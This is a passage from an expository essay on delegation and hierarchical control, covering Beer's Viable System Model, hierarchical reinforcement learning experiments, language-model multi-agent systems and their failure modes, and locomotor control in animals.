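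The multiplication also holds only if nobody checks the result. If the intention is a production target and the owner measures output on the shop floor, she can raise her orders in proportion to the shortfall. With an amplification constant of 9, output reaches 84% of the target instead of 59%, and an integral term would eventually remove the remaining error.

But the owner needs a measurement that hasn't come up through the same layers. If five hand-offs also shrink the reported output to 59% of the real figure, the integral term will keep raising orders until real output is 69% above the target. A researcher could measure the losses in each direction by asking people at every level for the current target and output, and comparing their answers with the records.

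### Beer's five functions

Stafford Beer's Viable System Model describes what an organisation needs besides a chain of command. Beer identified five functions, which he called Systems 1 to 5. A bakery chain might carry them out as follows.

| System | Function | In the bakery chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doing the work and dealing with local conditions | The individual bakeries |
| 2 | Keeping units from disturbing one another | A shared delivery timetable |
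| 3 | Setting targets and dividing resources in the present | The operations manager |
| 4 | Watching the outside world and the future | Staff who study competitors and changing tastes |
| 5 | Deciding what the organisation is for and what it won't do | The board |

The structure repeats at every level. Each bakery has its own operations, such as baking and serving, and a rota that keeps them from getting in each other's way. It also needs someone to set the day's targets, someone to notice that a school is opening nearby, and some idea of what kind of shop it should be. The whole chain may in turn be one operating unit of a food company. System 3 can't match the variety of conditions in every bakery, so it sets targets and works from summaries.

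*The Viable System Model & Multi-Scale Agency*, a 2026 essay, translates the model into the language of active inference. Targets go down as predictions, and reports come up as prediction errors. The essay calls the translation approximate and leaves open how an observer should identify the basic units. This is a serious gap, because the same firm may look quite different depending on whether the units are bakeries, departments or individual people.

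System 2 covers a problem that the other models of firms leave out, which is that two units may both do their jobs correctly and still make each other's work harder. Suppose one bakery has 40 more sacks of flour than another. Moving 20 sacks would even them out, but if the first bakery sends 20 while the second collects 20, the second ends up with 40 more. The next week they do the same thing in reverse. If each moves 10% extra to be safe, the difference grows from 40 sacks to 48 and then to about 58.

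A timetable showing each bakery the other's planned transfers would solve this. Better managers wouldn't, because each bakery was already moving the right amount. The essay gives a similar example of two teams that react to three-week-old information and overcorrect by 5%. Their swings grow by 5% a round, reaching 2.7 times the original size after about 20 rounds, but settle down when both teams follow a slowly changing shared schedule. System 2 makes delegation to several units workable, though it delegates nothing itself. Without it, the operations manager would have to sort out every clash.

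Damping is also the easiest part of Beer's model to test. Researchers can give some pairs of units a shared schedule, leave others without one and compare the swings. The swings should get worse with longer delays and stronger corrections. Testing whether an organisation needs all five functions to survive is much harder. Almost every firm has somebody who follows the news, so an analyst who knows which firms survived can find a System 4 in every survivor and call it missing or too weak in the firms that failed. A fair test would need fixed criteria for each function, including what counts as a unit, and judges who rated the firms before anyone knew which would fail.

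## Experiments with hierarchical reinforcement learning

Researchers can train one artificial agent with a hierarchy and another without, and compare them, whereas they can't rerun a firm's history without its managers. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, which leads to a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which it changes to collect more reward. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor *γ*, slightly below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on.

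Learning is hard when rewards are rare. If a robot gets one point for reaching the exit of a maze and nothing on the way, it has to reach the exit by chance before it has anything to learn from. With four possible actions at each step, there are about 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 steps, and perhaps only a few end at the exit.

### Options

The search gets shorter if the agent can choose whole stretches of behaviour. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call such a stretch an option and define it by where it may start, how it acts and when it stops. An option for opening doors may start wherever there is a door, reaches for the knob and turns it, and stops once the door is open. When the agent chooses an option with a target like this, it delegates the individual movements to the option, which selects each one according to the current state and so can try again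 if the hand slips.

The best value an agent can get from state *s* by choosing among options is

*V(s) = maxₒ E[r + γᵏV(s′)]*.

Here *o* is any option available in *s*, *k* is the number of steps it takes, *r* is the discounted reward it collects on the way, *s′* is the state where it stops, and *E* is the expected value. Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and two options lead to different doorways, with no reward on the way. One takes three steps to a doorway worth 0.5, and the other takes eight steps to a doorway worth 0.9. The first option is worth 0.9³ × 0.5 = 0.36 and the second 0.9⁸ × 0.9 = 0.39, so the agent should choose the second, and it can work this out without considering the individual steps.

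Now suppose the agent always has four options of five steps each. A sequence of four options covers 20 steps, and there are only 256 such sequences. But the agent can follow only paths made of those options, so it can't reach an exit that isn't on one of them, however long it trains.

Sutton and colleagues showed a benefit and a limitation of planning with options in a simulated building with four rooms. Each room had two options, one for each doorway, that took the agent there from anywhere in the room. When the goal was in a doorway, planning with these options gave every cell an accurate value after two rounds of calculation, while planning with single steps spread accurate values by only one cell per round. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not fully solve the problem, because they always stopped at doorways.

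The researchers then let the agent use single steps as well as options. This made every path available again, and values were close to correct throughout the building by the fourth round. However, the agent now had six choices in each cell of a room instead of the original four, so options don't always reduce the computation needed for planning.

### Managers that hide the reward

Sutton and colleagues wrote the doorway options by hand. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton had already described a hierarchy in which every level learns its own job. They divided a maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on, and gave each area a manager, which was a small learning program. A manager can order the level below to move to the next area north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within the current area. Only the lowest level moves the agent.

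The scheme has two rules. Under reward hiding, a manager rewards the level below for carrying out its orders, even mistaken ones, and gives no reward for disobedience, even when it happens to lead to the goal. Under information hiding, a manager receives the agent's location only in as much detail as its own orders require, and the level below has no access to the orders the manager has received.

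Reward hiding lets the lower levels learn before the system has found the goal. A worker that a manager wrongly sends east still learns how to go east. Reward hiding also removes the conflict of interest in Aghion and Tirole's model of firms, since the worker's only objective is the reward its manager gives it, which firms can't normally arrange with people.

In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system was slower at first than an ordinary learner, because it wasted many steps on impossible orders and on searches in the wrong area. Later it learned to reach the goal much faster. The same happened after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, because the system could already navigate the maze but first had to learn not to search the old location. They made little effort to tune either learner, so the size of the difference isn't very informative.

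The feudal scheme also has drawbacks. Every worker has to learn to carry out all the orders it might receive, including useless ones. And a manager that observes only which quarter the agent is in may be unable to solve the problem if what happens next depends on the agent's position within that quarter. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) later applied the scheme to teams of agents. It scaled to larger teams substantially better than giving every agent the same reward, provided that the managers had an adequate set of subgoals to choose from.

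### The best policy for the whole and for each part

Workers that each do their own job perfectly may still perform badly together, even with sensible subgoals. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguishes hierarchical optimality from recursive optimality. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the most reward of all the policies the hierarchy allows. It is recursively optimal if each subtask has the best policy for its own goal, given how the subtasks below it behave.

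Dietterich's example is a maze with two rooms. A robot starts in the left room, the goal is in the right room, and each move costs one point. The hierarchy has two subtasks, leaving the left room and then walking to the goal. Suppose the robot starts three moves from the lower door and five from the upper door:

| Door | Moves to the door | Moves from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
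| Lower | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Upper | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The lower door is the best exit for the subtask of leaving the room, so the recursively optimal policy uses it and takes nine moves. The hierarchically optimal policy uses the upper door and takes seven. In the recursively optimal policy, both subtasks are already solved optimally on their own terms, so more training on leaving the room won't shorten the route.

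The programmer can fix this by penalizing the first subtask two points for using the upper door and six for using the lower one. But these penalties are wrong if the goal moves, whereas "leave by the nearest door" works as a subtask in any building. Dietterich accepted recursive optimality because a subtask that ignores what comes next is easier to reuse. Such a subtask can also ignore much of the state. In his experiments, hierarchical learning was much faster than ordinary learning when subtasks ignored irrelevant information.

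Badly chosen subgoals can keep the robot from ever reaching the goal, which is worse than wasting two moves. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer decides that the second subtask ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the right room. From most positions in that room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the left room, leaves it again, and repeats this forever. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make.

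### Do learned hierarchies help?

The four-room building became a common test for programs that discover useful options, and many of these programs learned faster than a simple learner without options. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that the options weren't responsible for the speedup. The programs typically learned to carry out a new option by experience replay, learning repeatedly from stored records of past steps. Replay can speed up learning even without options.

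Jong and colleagues compared three agents, which all learned in the ordinary way for their first 20 trips to the goal. The first agent then continued as before. The second received the doorways as subgoals and used replay to learn options for reaching them. The third used the same amount of replay on the whole task, without options. Averaged over 50 runs, the second agent did much better than the first, but the third improved just as much, so replay accounted for the whole benefit in this experiment.

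In another experiment, Jong and colleagues had an agent learn how to reach the doorways while it was also learning the overall task. It did substantially worse than an agent without options, even though they had told it which doorways to aim for. They attributed this to poor exploration early in learning. Options can distort exploration because they keep taking the agent to the same places. An agent that chooses at random among four single steps and four doorway options takes five single steps in a row only about 3% of the time, so it rarely explores the corners of a room.

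By the late 2010s, hierarchical agents were succeeding at hard tasks where ordinary agents failed. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tried to find out why. They used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk round a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle aside or push a block to a target. In the best hierarchical method, the higher level chose a new position for the robot every ten steps, and the lower level moved the robot's joints to reach it. Over 10 million training steps, hierarchical agents did well, while ordinary agents made almost no progress.

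A hierarchical agent might do better because it has more useful experiences or because it learns more from the same ones. To separate these explanations, Nachum and colleagues trained a "shadow" agent without a hierarchy, taking 30% of its training data from a hierarchical agent's experience and the rest from its own. When trained on rewards summed over three steps, the shadow agent did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. A single policy could therefore move the joints and solve the whole task, as long as something else supplied good experience.

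Nachum and colleagues then replaced the hierarchical agent with two simpler ways of exploring. One method switched between a policy for maximizing the reward and a policy for reaching randomly chosen positions. The other trained five policies on the same reward and, every few steps, randomly chose which one controlled the agent. Each method roughly matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. They concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from better exploration.

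This is strong evidence that these tasks don't require a higher-level controller that learns which targets to set. It is weaker evidence about lower-level controllers, because the first method still trained a policy to reach positions that something else had chosen. Both methods also did worse when their policies shared a single neural network. The experiments covered one task at a time, so they didn't test whether a skill from one task helps with the next, which is where delegation should be most useful.

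Mathematically, an agent that can observe the full state does not need delegation to perform as well as possible, because some policy that chooses every action afresh does at least as well as any hierarchy. The remaining question is whether an agent can find such a policy in a reasonable time.

### Subgoals inside sequence models

In their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) describe hierarchy as a trade-off in which an agent typically gives up some performance to learn from less experience. For example, a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors doesn't have to learn the movements again, but it may fail to open a stuck door that needs an unusual push. They also warn that discovering a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the problem without one.

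Skill discovery is easier to justify if the agent will face many tasks. Suppose an agent needs a million steps to discover a set of skills, which then reduce the learning time for each new task from 100,000 steps to 20,000. The skills save 80,000 steps per task, so the total saving exceeds the million steps used for discovery on the thirteenth task. In an experiment with a single task, this hierarchy would look wasteful because the agent would use 920,000 more steps than it would without the skills.

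Researchers can also save resources by extracting a hierarchy from existing data. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) does this with autoregressive models, which predict the next item in a sequence and include the models behind chatbots. The researchers trained small models from scratch to predict the movements of expert agents that visited coloured places in a certain order. Some experts moved on a grid, and others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The training data didn't include the expert's current destination, but in the grid experiment the researchers could identify it from the model's internal activity with a simple linear classifier.

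They could also change the destination. For each place, they trained a small adjustment to the activity about halfway through the model. Applying these adjustments in sequence made the model visit the places in longer sequences and new orders with a high success rate. The adjustment sets the destination and the model determines the movements, so this fits the definition of delegation.

A second network then learned to produce the adjustments without destination labels. It kept each adjustment steady for many steps and switched to a new one almost exactly when the expert changed destination. Finally, an agent was trained with reinforcement learning to choose the adjustments for new tasks. It was rewarded only if it visited every place in the right order, and it learned to succeed most of the time.

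Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same model failed. Because it chose single actions, it had around a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt, and at exactly that rate there is a 37% chance that a million attempts would all fail. An older hierarchical method also failed, as did a version of the new method that had to choose a new adjustment at every step, although this version succeeded fairly often at the start. Its failure suggests that holding an adjustment steady helped the agent work out which choices had earned the reward, as well as explore.

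That would be a benefit beyond the exploration that Nachum and colleagues identified, but the two results are hard to compare. Kobayashi and colleagues didn't test the simpler exploration methods that had worked well in 2019. They also built their tasks out of subgoals and trained the models on experts pursuing those same subgoals, which strongly favours hierarchy. They advise caution for this reason and want to test the method on larger models and tasks. For now, the experiments support the widening claim for tasks with reusable parts, at least when the agent can get the right parts easily.

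### When both levels learn at once

A higher-level controller learns the value of its orders by giving them and observing the results. If the lower-level controller is still learning, those results go out of date. Suppose a manager program can send a worker program to a north door, where the reward is 10, or to a south door, where the reward is 4. At first, the worker reaches the north door in one out of ten attempts and the south door in half of its attempts. The average reward is therefore 1 for the north order and 2 for the south order, so the manager learns to prefer the south door.

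After practising on other tasks, the worker reaches either door 95% of the time. The order to go north is now worth 9.5 and the other order 3.8, but the manager still values north at 1. If the manager chooses at random one time in ten and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, it needs about four more trips north before it prefers that door. Those trips take about 80 orders, and the worker may have changed again by then. This is the learning version of the problem that engineers avoid with time-scale separation.

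Dietterich's proof that his method reaches a recursively optimal policy works from the bottom up. The policies for the lowest subtasks converge first, which gives the tasks above them a fixed problem to learn. But the proof assumes unlimited training and gives no bound on how long convergence takes.

Dayan and Hinton's managers learn only when the levels below them have carried out their orders. In the example, the manager would ignore the failed trips and value the north door at 10 from the first success. But this means that an order that works one time in ten can look as good as one that always works.

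A simpler solution is to stop training the lower level before training the higher one. Kobayashi and colleagues froze their sequence model before training the network that steered it. When they trained the two together, the steering network usually switched only once, at the very beginning of a sequence. Reinforcement learning with the resulting adjustments almost never succeeded.

That is good evidence for freezing the lower level in this system, but out-of-date estimates may not be why freezing helps. A steering network that outputs only one command has little control over the sequence, perhaps because the model below it learned to perform the whole task. Jong and colleagues also didn't attribute their agent's slow learning to changing options. Training both levels together can clearly go wrong, but these experiments don't establish that the moving target is the main cause.

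### Subtasks that outlive their purpose

A subtask can also cause problems after both levels have finished learning, if it continues when the reason for it no longer holds. Wray and Laird (2003), in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, studied this problem in programs that break a task into subtasks while running. One such program, TacAir-Soar, flew simulated military aircraft. It had over 450 subtasks and sometimes ran more than ten levels of subtasks at once.

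When its orders allow deadly force, the program attacks offensively if friendly planes equal or outnumber enemy planes, and defensively if they don't. It has to count the planes over time and store the result. Suppose it counts three enemy planes and two friendly ones and begins a defensive attack, and then one enemy plane flees. The numbers are now equal, so the program should switch to an offensive attack, but its stored count of enemy planes is still three. Unless something prompts a recount, it continues the defensive attack. The subtasks may be flying the plane well while other friendly pilots expect an offensive attack and act accordingly.

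Programmers can write a rule that discards the count when an enemy leaves, but they would need such a rule for every stored assumption that a change at a higher level could make false. With 450 subtasks, they would have about 100,000 pairs to check. Wray and Laird wanted the program's basic machinery to do this instead. Their solution, Dynamic Hierarchical Justification, tracks the higher-level facts that each subtask depends on. When one of those facts changes, it removes the subtask and everything the subtask had stored. The program can then count again and choose a new attack. However, this may throw away useful work.

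Options have a similar problem if the agent always runs them to the end. Sutton and colleagues suggest that the agent check at every step whether switching to another option is worth more than continuing, and switch if it is. They prove that this never reduces the expected reward if the agent's values are correct. In one of their examples, an agent travels across open ground using options that each lead to a landmark. The shortest possible route takes 425 steps. The agent takes 600 if it goes all the way to each landmark and 474 if it can switch early, which recovers almost three-quarters of the steps lost by using options.

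This rule wouldn't have helped the aircraft, because it would have compared the two attacks using the old count. It also requires the higher level to check the option at every step, which uses some of the capacity that delegation was supposed to free. Klissarov and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which an agent that reconsiders more often responds better to changes but needs more computation.

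## Language-model agents that assign work to other agents and controllers

A language model becomes an agent when a program runs the searches, calculations or commands the model writes and returns the results to it. Managers in hierarchical reinforcement learning choose from a fixed set of orders, but a language-model agent can write any order in ordinary language and give it to another agent. The second agent starts with little information beyond the order itself.

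### Writing a task for a subagent

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how the company's research tool divides up a question. A lead agent makes a plan, saves it to a memory store and typically starts three to five subagents at once. Each subagent searches on its own, judges what it finds and returns a condensed result. The lead agent combines the results, decides whether to start another round, and then passes everything to a separate agent that adds citations.

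This saves space in the lead agent's context window, which is the text a model can take into account at once. In Anthropic's system, the window holds 200,000 tokens. If five subagents each read 100,000 tokens of web pages and return 1,000, the lead agent takes in 5,000 tokens instead of 500,000, which would not fit. Running subagents in parallel, and letting each use several tools at once, also cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions.

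In Anthropic's system, the lead agent has to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic now gives the lead agent rules of thumb for how many agents and tool calls to use, such as one agent with three to ten tool calls for simple fact-finding.

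A short result doesn't show how the subagent reached it. Human testers noticed that early agents chose content farms, which produce pages designed to rank highly in search engines, over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. A summary of a content farm can look like a summary of good research. Anthropic's engineers couldn't tell why agents were missing obvious information until they started recording every step the agents took. The lead agent also can't steer its subagents while they work, and one slow search can hold up the whole system.

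### More agents or more tokens?

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with a Claude Opus 4 lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. But multi-agent systems use nearly four times as many tokens as single agents (about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times). On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The team may therefore have done better mainly because it read more. That would still be a benefit of delegation if a single agent couldn't have fitted the same reading into its context window.

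In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of using several agents from the effect of using more computation. They compared single agents with four kinds of team, keeping the tools, prompts and total number of reasoning rounds the same. The study covered six benchmarks and 260 combinations of model, benchmark and agent arrangement. In the centralised teams, a lead agent assigned work to subagents and checked their results.

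| Task | Success of a single agent | Success of a centralised team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

Averaged over the six benchmarks, single agents succeeded 45.5% of the time and centralised teams 44.0%. The small difference in software repair means little because each combination attempted only 20 tasks, but the differences in finance and crafting are far too large to dismiss. For the same performance, a centralised team needed about 3.9 times as many tokens as a single agent, and a team whose subagents also communicated with one another needed about 6.2 times as many.

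### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

The financial questions could be divided among subagents that did not need each other's results to begin. One could study news and regulation, another the company's official filings, and a third the effects on its operations. A single agent working through the same sources in turn covered them less thoroughly.

The crafting tasks did not divide well. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Using separate agents for the first two jobs was redundant, since any agent could look up the recipe instantly and see the inventory. In longer tasks, each step changes what is available for the next, so the agents must keep updating one another. All four kinds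 of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This can't explain the crafting result, because single agents did even better on the office tasks, where centralised teams lost almost nothing, so the structure of the task must matter too. Their statistical model predicts success rates only roughly, explaining about 37% of the variation in combinations it wasn't fitted to, but it picks the best arrangement for 87% of those combinations. The language models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models can do more of these tasks alone, so teams should help less, but people also give them longer tasks.

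Splitting a task into subtasks leaves fewer steps for each one. In a small pilot study, *VReAct* (2026), a limit of 12 steps left three for each of four subtasks. That was enough to retrieve a document, read it and finish, but not to reword a failed search. One of the 12 runs that followed a plan gave the correct answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without a plan. A higher limit might have changed this result.

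A plan can fail partly because of the agent that carries it out, and how much a better agent helps depends on the task. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compared a general-purpose executor with executors designed for particular types of plan. The specialised executors raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, but only from 36% to 44% on a software-repair benchmark.

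### Failures that don't reach the planner

Cemri and colleagues published the best-known classification of failures in multi-agent systems in 2025. For the first version, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), experts examined five systems on 150 tasks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a later version with 1,642 records from seven systems. The classification has 14 kinds of failure in three groups, and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists many of them:

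- Failures of system design include poor task descriptions and agents that ignore their instructions.
- Failures between agents include withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and carrying on when an order is unclear.
- Failures of verification include stopping too early and accepting a wrong answer as correct.

According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models won't fix all of these problems, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable. But the first version of their study found that clearer roles and better coordination were not enough either. The classification is more useful as a checklist than as evidence against teams, since an agent working alone can also ignore its instructions or stop too early.

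An unchecked mistake can spread from one agent to others. In one case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later ones gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors multiplied 17.2-fold when a program joined the subagents' answers, and 4.4-fold when a lead agent checked them. These figures measure extra work in the agents' transcripts. The effect on results was much smaller, with teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

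Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, ask whether failures at lower levels reach the planner in time to change the plan. If they don't, a hierarchy can efficiently carry out the wrong plan. Messages between agents may also omit the one piece of evidence that would have led the planner to reject the plan.

A subagent can report a failure only if something detects it. The workers in Garicano's model always recognise a problem they can't solve, but language models often don't. Cai and colleagues compile results in which GPT-4 initially solved 16% of a set of graph-colouring problems. Its score fell to 2% when it checked and corrected its own answers, and rose to 38% with a reliable external checker. GPT-4 is an old model, and self-checking did help it on another planning task, though the external checker helped more there too.

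The content of the failure report also matters. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, had language models write plans for groups of machines such as trucks, drones and robot arms. Control software then tried to find movements that carried out each plan without breaking physical or safety limits. In one example, two trucks had to cross a yard within 20 seconds while staying at least a metre apart. The model's first routes had the trucks meeting in the middle. After a report of the collision, the model sent one truck on a 37-metre detour, which would take 37 seconds at a metre per second. After a report of the missed deadline, it found two 20-metre routes that kept the trucks about seven metres apart.

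The researchers compared three ways of handling such failures, with 140 runs for each model and method:

| Model | No new plan after a failure | New plan after a bare error notice | New plan after a detailed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 63.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 50.0% | 58.6% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.1% | 65.0% | 76.4% |

For GPT-5, the chance to retry added about nine percentage points, and information about what went wrong added another 24. This is strong evidence that escalation works better when the lower level explains the failure. It is weaker evidence about whether reports arrive in time, because the control software found the problems before any machine moved.

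*SAGE* (2026) tested recovery from failures introduced during execution. When a subgoal failed, the planner rewrote only the remaining part of that subgoal. This recovered from every failure. Replanning the whole task did too, but it took 2.4 to 3.3 times as many calls to the language model. A lower-level failure therefore doesn't always need to be passed to the top level.

### Agents that build a sorting machine's controller

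The lower-level controller can also be an ordinary program that the agents write. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*, had agents build and revise the software for a small sorting station with a conveyor belt, a robot arm, a camera and two light sensors. A controller agent was responsible for the whole station, a robot agent for the arm, and a camera agent for the camera. All three used the same language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. A human operator set the task and helped when needed, and ChatGPT relayed the messages.

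The first job was to put blocks into three storage places in turn, whatever their colour, so the station didn't need the camera. The robot agent supplied a program to move the arm, and the controller agent wrote a main loop that ran the belt and called the arm program. When a block reached the robot, the loop stopped the belt, let the block settle, checked for a free storage place and called the arm. It restarted the belt only after the sensor showed the block was gone. If every place was full, it kept the belt stopped and waited for the operator.

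For the second job, the camera agent added a program that took five pictures of each block. The main loop stored the result in a queue and used it when the block reached the robot. The station first sorted every block by colour or shape. The agents then revised the software so that the arm picked up only cubes. Logs and video record the station doing these tasks. The trials show that agents can do this kind of work on one machine, but included no comparison with a human engineer or a single agent.

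The agents divided decisions between the main loop and the robot module differently in each program. In the first job, the main loop handled full storage. In the second, the robot module checked the chosen place while planning its movement and could reject the order. In the program that sorted every block, the main loop kept reading the sensors while the arm moved, but in the other two it waited for the arm to finish. The records don't include a reason for these differences, so an engineer revising the software can't tell which choices were deliberate.

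The controller agent was also slow to delegate. Its written instructions assigned the robot's movements to the robot agent, but the controller agent wrote the movement code itself, using software libraries that the robot agent had installed. It handed the job over only after an explicit reminder. In the second job, the robot agent was responsible for the robot but lacked the device's configured identity, so it used another identifier until a later handoff corrected the mistake.

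Finding faults also sometimes required outside help. When messages from the belt and sensor hardware repeatedly failed an error check, the controller agent suspected wrong communication settings. It inspected the raw data only after an external request, and then found that its own code was reading five bytes of a six-byte reply.

Another report included a claim that the agents had not checked. The main loop couldn't read the sensors while it waited for the camera's result, but according to the report, the loop would miss nothing because it had already sent the belt a stop command. Whether this is true depends on how quickly the belt stops. If the belt moves at 10 centimetres a second and runs on for half a second, a five-centimetre block can pass through a sensor's beam unread. Liu and colleagues recommend measuring such timings instead of inferring them from the code.

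### Are the nested loops missing?

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that language-model agents lack the layered control of nervous systems. The cortex adds flexible prediction to older, faster loops such as spinal reflexes without replacing them, and the results of the animal's actions constantly recalibrate those predictions.

Developers build language-model agents in a different order, first training a model to predict text and then surrounding it with a program that stores its memory, runs its tools and decides when to retry or stop. The essay calls the boundary between the two the Cartesian cut, after Descartes's division of mind and body. Any information the model needs about the system's state must cross this boundary as text or other symbols. The essay predicts that this will make agents sensitive to small changes in the surrounding program and poor at judging the effects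 of their actions.

The first prediction has some support. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, cite a study in which redesigning the interface between an agent and its computer substantially improved software repair without changing the model.

The sorting station, however, has nested loops. The robot module moves the arm, the main loop responds to the sensors and calls the robot module, and the agents revise both programs. No language model has to handle each block. The lower loops run outside the model, just as the walker's spinal reflexes run outside her cortex. The station is a counterexample to any argument that the whole system must lack inner loops because the model lacks them.

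The station's levels are still much less closely connected than those of a nervous system. A walker's higher loops receive signals throughout each step and can intervene before she falls, while the agents work from logs and test results and change the program between runs. If the storage fills up during the first job, the main loop calls the operator rather than the agents that wrote the loop.

The error messages didn't reveal the cause of the fault in the six-byte reply. The raw bytes that solved the problem also reached the model as text, so the fault doesn't confirm the essay's concern about a narrow channel. The agent already had the channel it needed but hadn't requested the right reading. A summary does harm only when it omits something the higher level needs and can't request.

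The essay compares artificial agents with brains but leaves open which features of brains an agent needs. It argues that separating the model from the surrounding program makes agents easier to build, inspect and restrict. It also says this separation is weakening, because developers increasingly train models on the results of the models' own actions. Decisions about when to stop or try again can then move from the program into the model.

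Connecting agents more closely to controllers would create other problems. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyse agents that can change a controller while it is running, from adjusting its parameters to rewriting its goals. Gradual adjustment and switching between controllers can each be safe alone but unstable when combined, and delays in the agent's decisions make stability harder to maintain. The sorting station avoids this danger because its control logic stays fixed during a run, but this also means its agents can't rewrite that logic to deal with an unexpected problem until the run is over.

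## Experiments on people and animals

To find out which level of a nervous system controls an action, researchers have to cut a connection, disturb a movement or give someone a second task, and then infer the answer from the result. They cannot read it in a program, as an engineer can with a sorting station.

### One signal, several gaits

If lower-level circuits handle the details of walking, a very simple signal should be enough to start it. *Anatomical Location of the Mesencephalic Locomotor Region and Its Possible Role* (Sherman, Fuller and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1966 experiment in which Shik, Severin and Orlovsky made cats walk by applying an electric current to a small region of the midbrain. The cats were decerebrate, meaning a cut through the midbrain had disconnected the cortex and most of the rest of the brain above the cut.

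*Locomotion* (Kiehn and Dougherty, 2013) describes how, as the stimulation increases, a resting animal stands up and starts to walk, then walks faster, and eventually gallops. The legs move in a different order in a gallop than in a walk. The stimulus doesn't specify that order, so circuits further down must determine when each muscle contracts.

Those circuits are mostly in the spinal cord. Early in the twentieth century, Thomas Graham Brown found that cats' hind legs could still bend and straighten rhythmically after he cut the spinal cord and removed the sensory input. A circuit that keeps time without sensory input is not a control loop, because it compares nothing with a target. During real walking, however, signals from muscles and skin adapt the steps to the ground. In *Simultaneous bidirectional hindlimb locomotion in decerebrate cats*, Lyakhovetskii, Merkulyeva and colleagues (2021)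 stimulated the spinal cords of cats standing on a treadmill with two separate belts. One hind leg walked forward while the other walked backward. The stimulation carried no information about the belts, so it must have come from the legs.

It is harder to tell whether the midbrain signal sets a target. It might set a speed for the lower circuits to hold, or only how hard they drive the muscles. An experimenter could test this by tilting the treadmill uphill. If the signal sets a speed, the muscles should work harder and the animal should keep its pace, but if it sets effort, the animal should slow down.

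An electric current also spreads to neighbouring cells, some of which stop movement. *The Mesencephalic Locomotor Region* (Ryczko, 2022) reviews newer experiments in which researchers made one type of excitatory cell in this region of the mouse brain sensitive to light. As the light got stronger, the mice went from walking and trotting to galloping and bounding, with footfalls close to those of normal running. Under constant light, the mice still slowed down and turned when they came to a wall, apparently because a separate circuit used visual input to steer. In rats and mice, electrical stimulation of the region produces walking on the ground and swimming under water, so the surroundings and the lower circuits determine details of the movement that the stimulation does not specify.

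When researchers switched off the light-sensitive cells, mice lost their fastest gaits but still explored at slower speeds. Other cells can evidently trigger movement too, so more than one controller can drive the spinal circuits.

All this is strong evidence that lower levels can produce walking on their own. It doesn't show what an animal gains from delegating walking to them, because a decerebrate cat has no wider problem to work on. Kiehn and Dougherty also note that an animal can walk normally over ground without its cortex but needs the visual part of the cortex to avoid an obstacle.

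### Looking for two loops in one person

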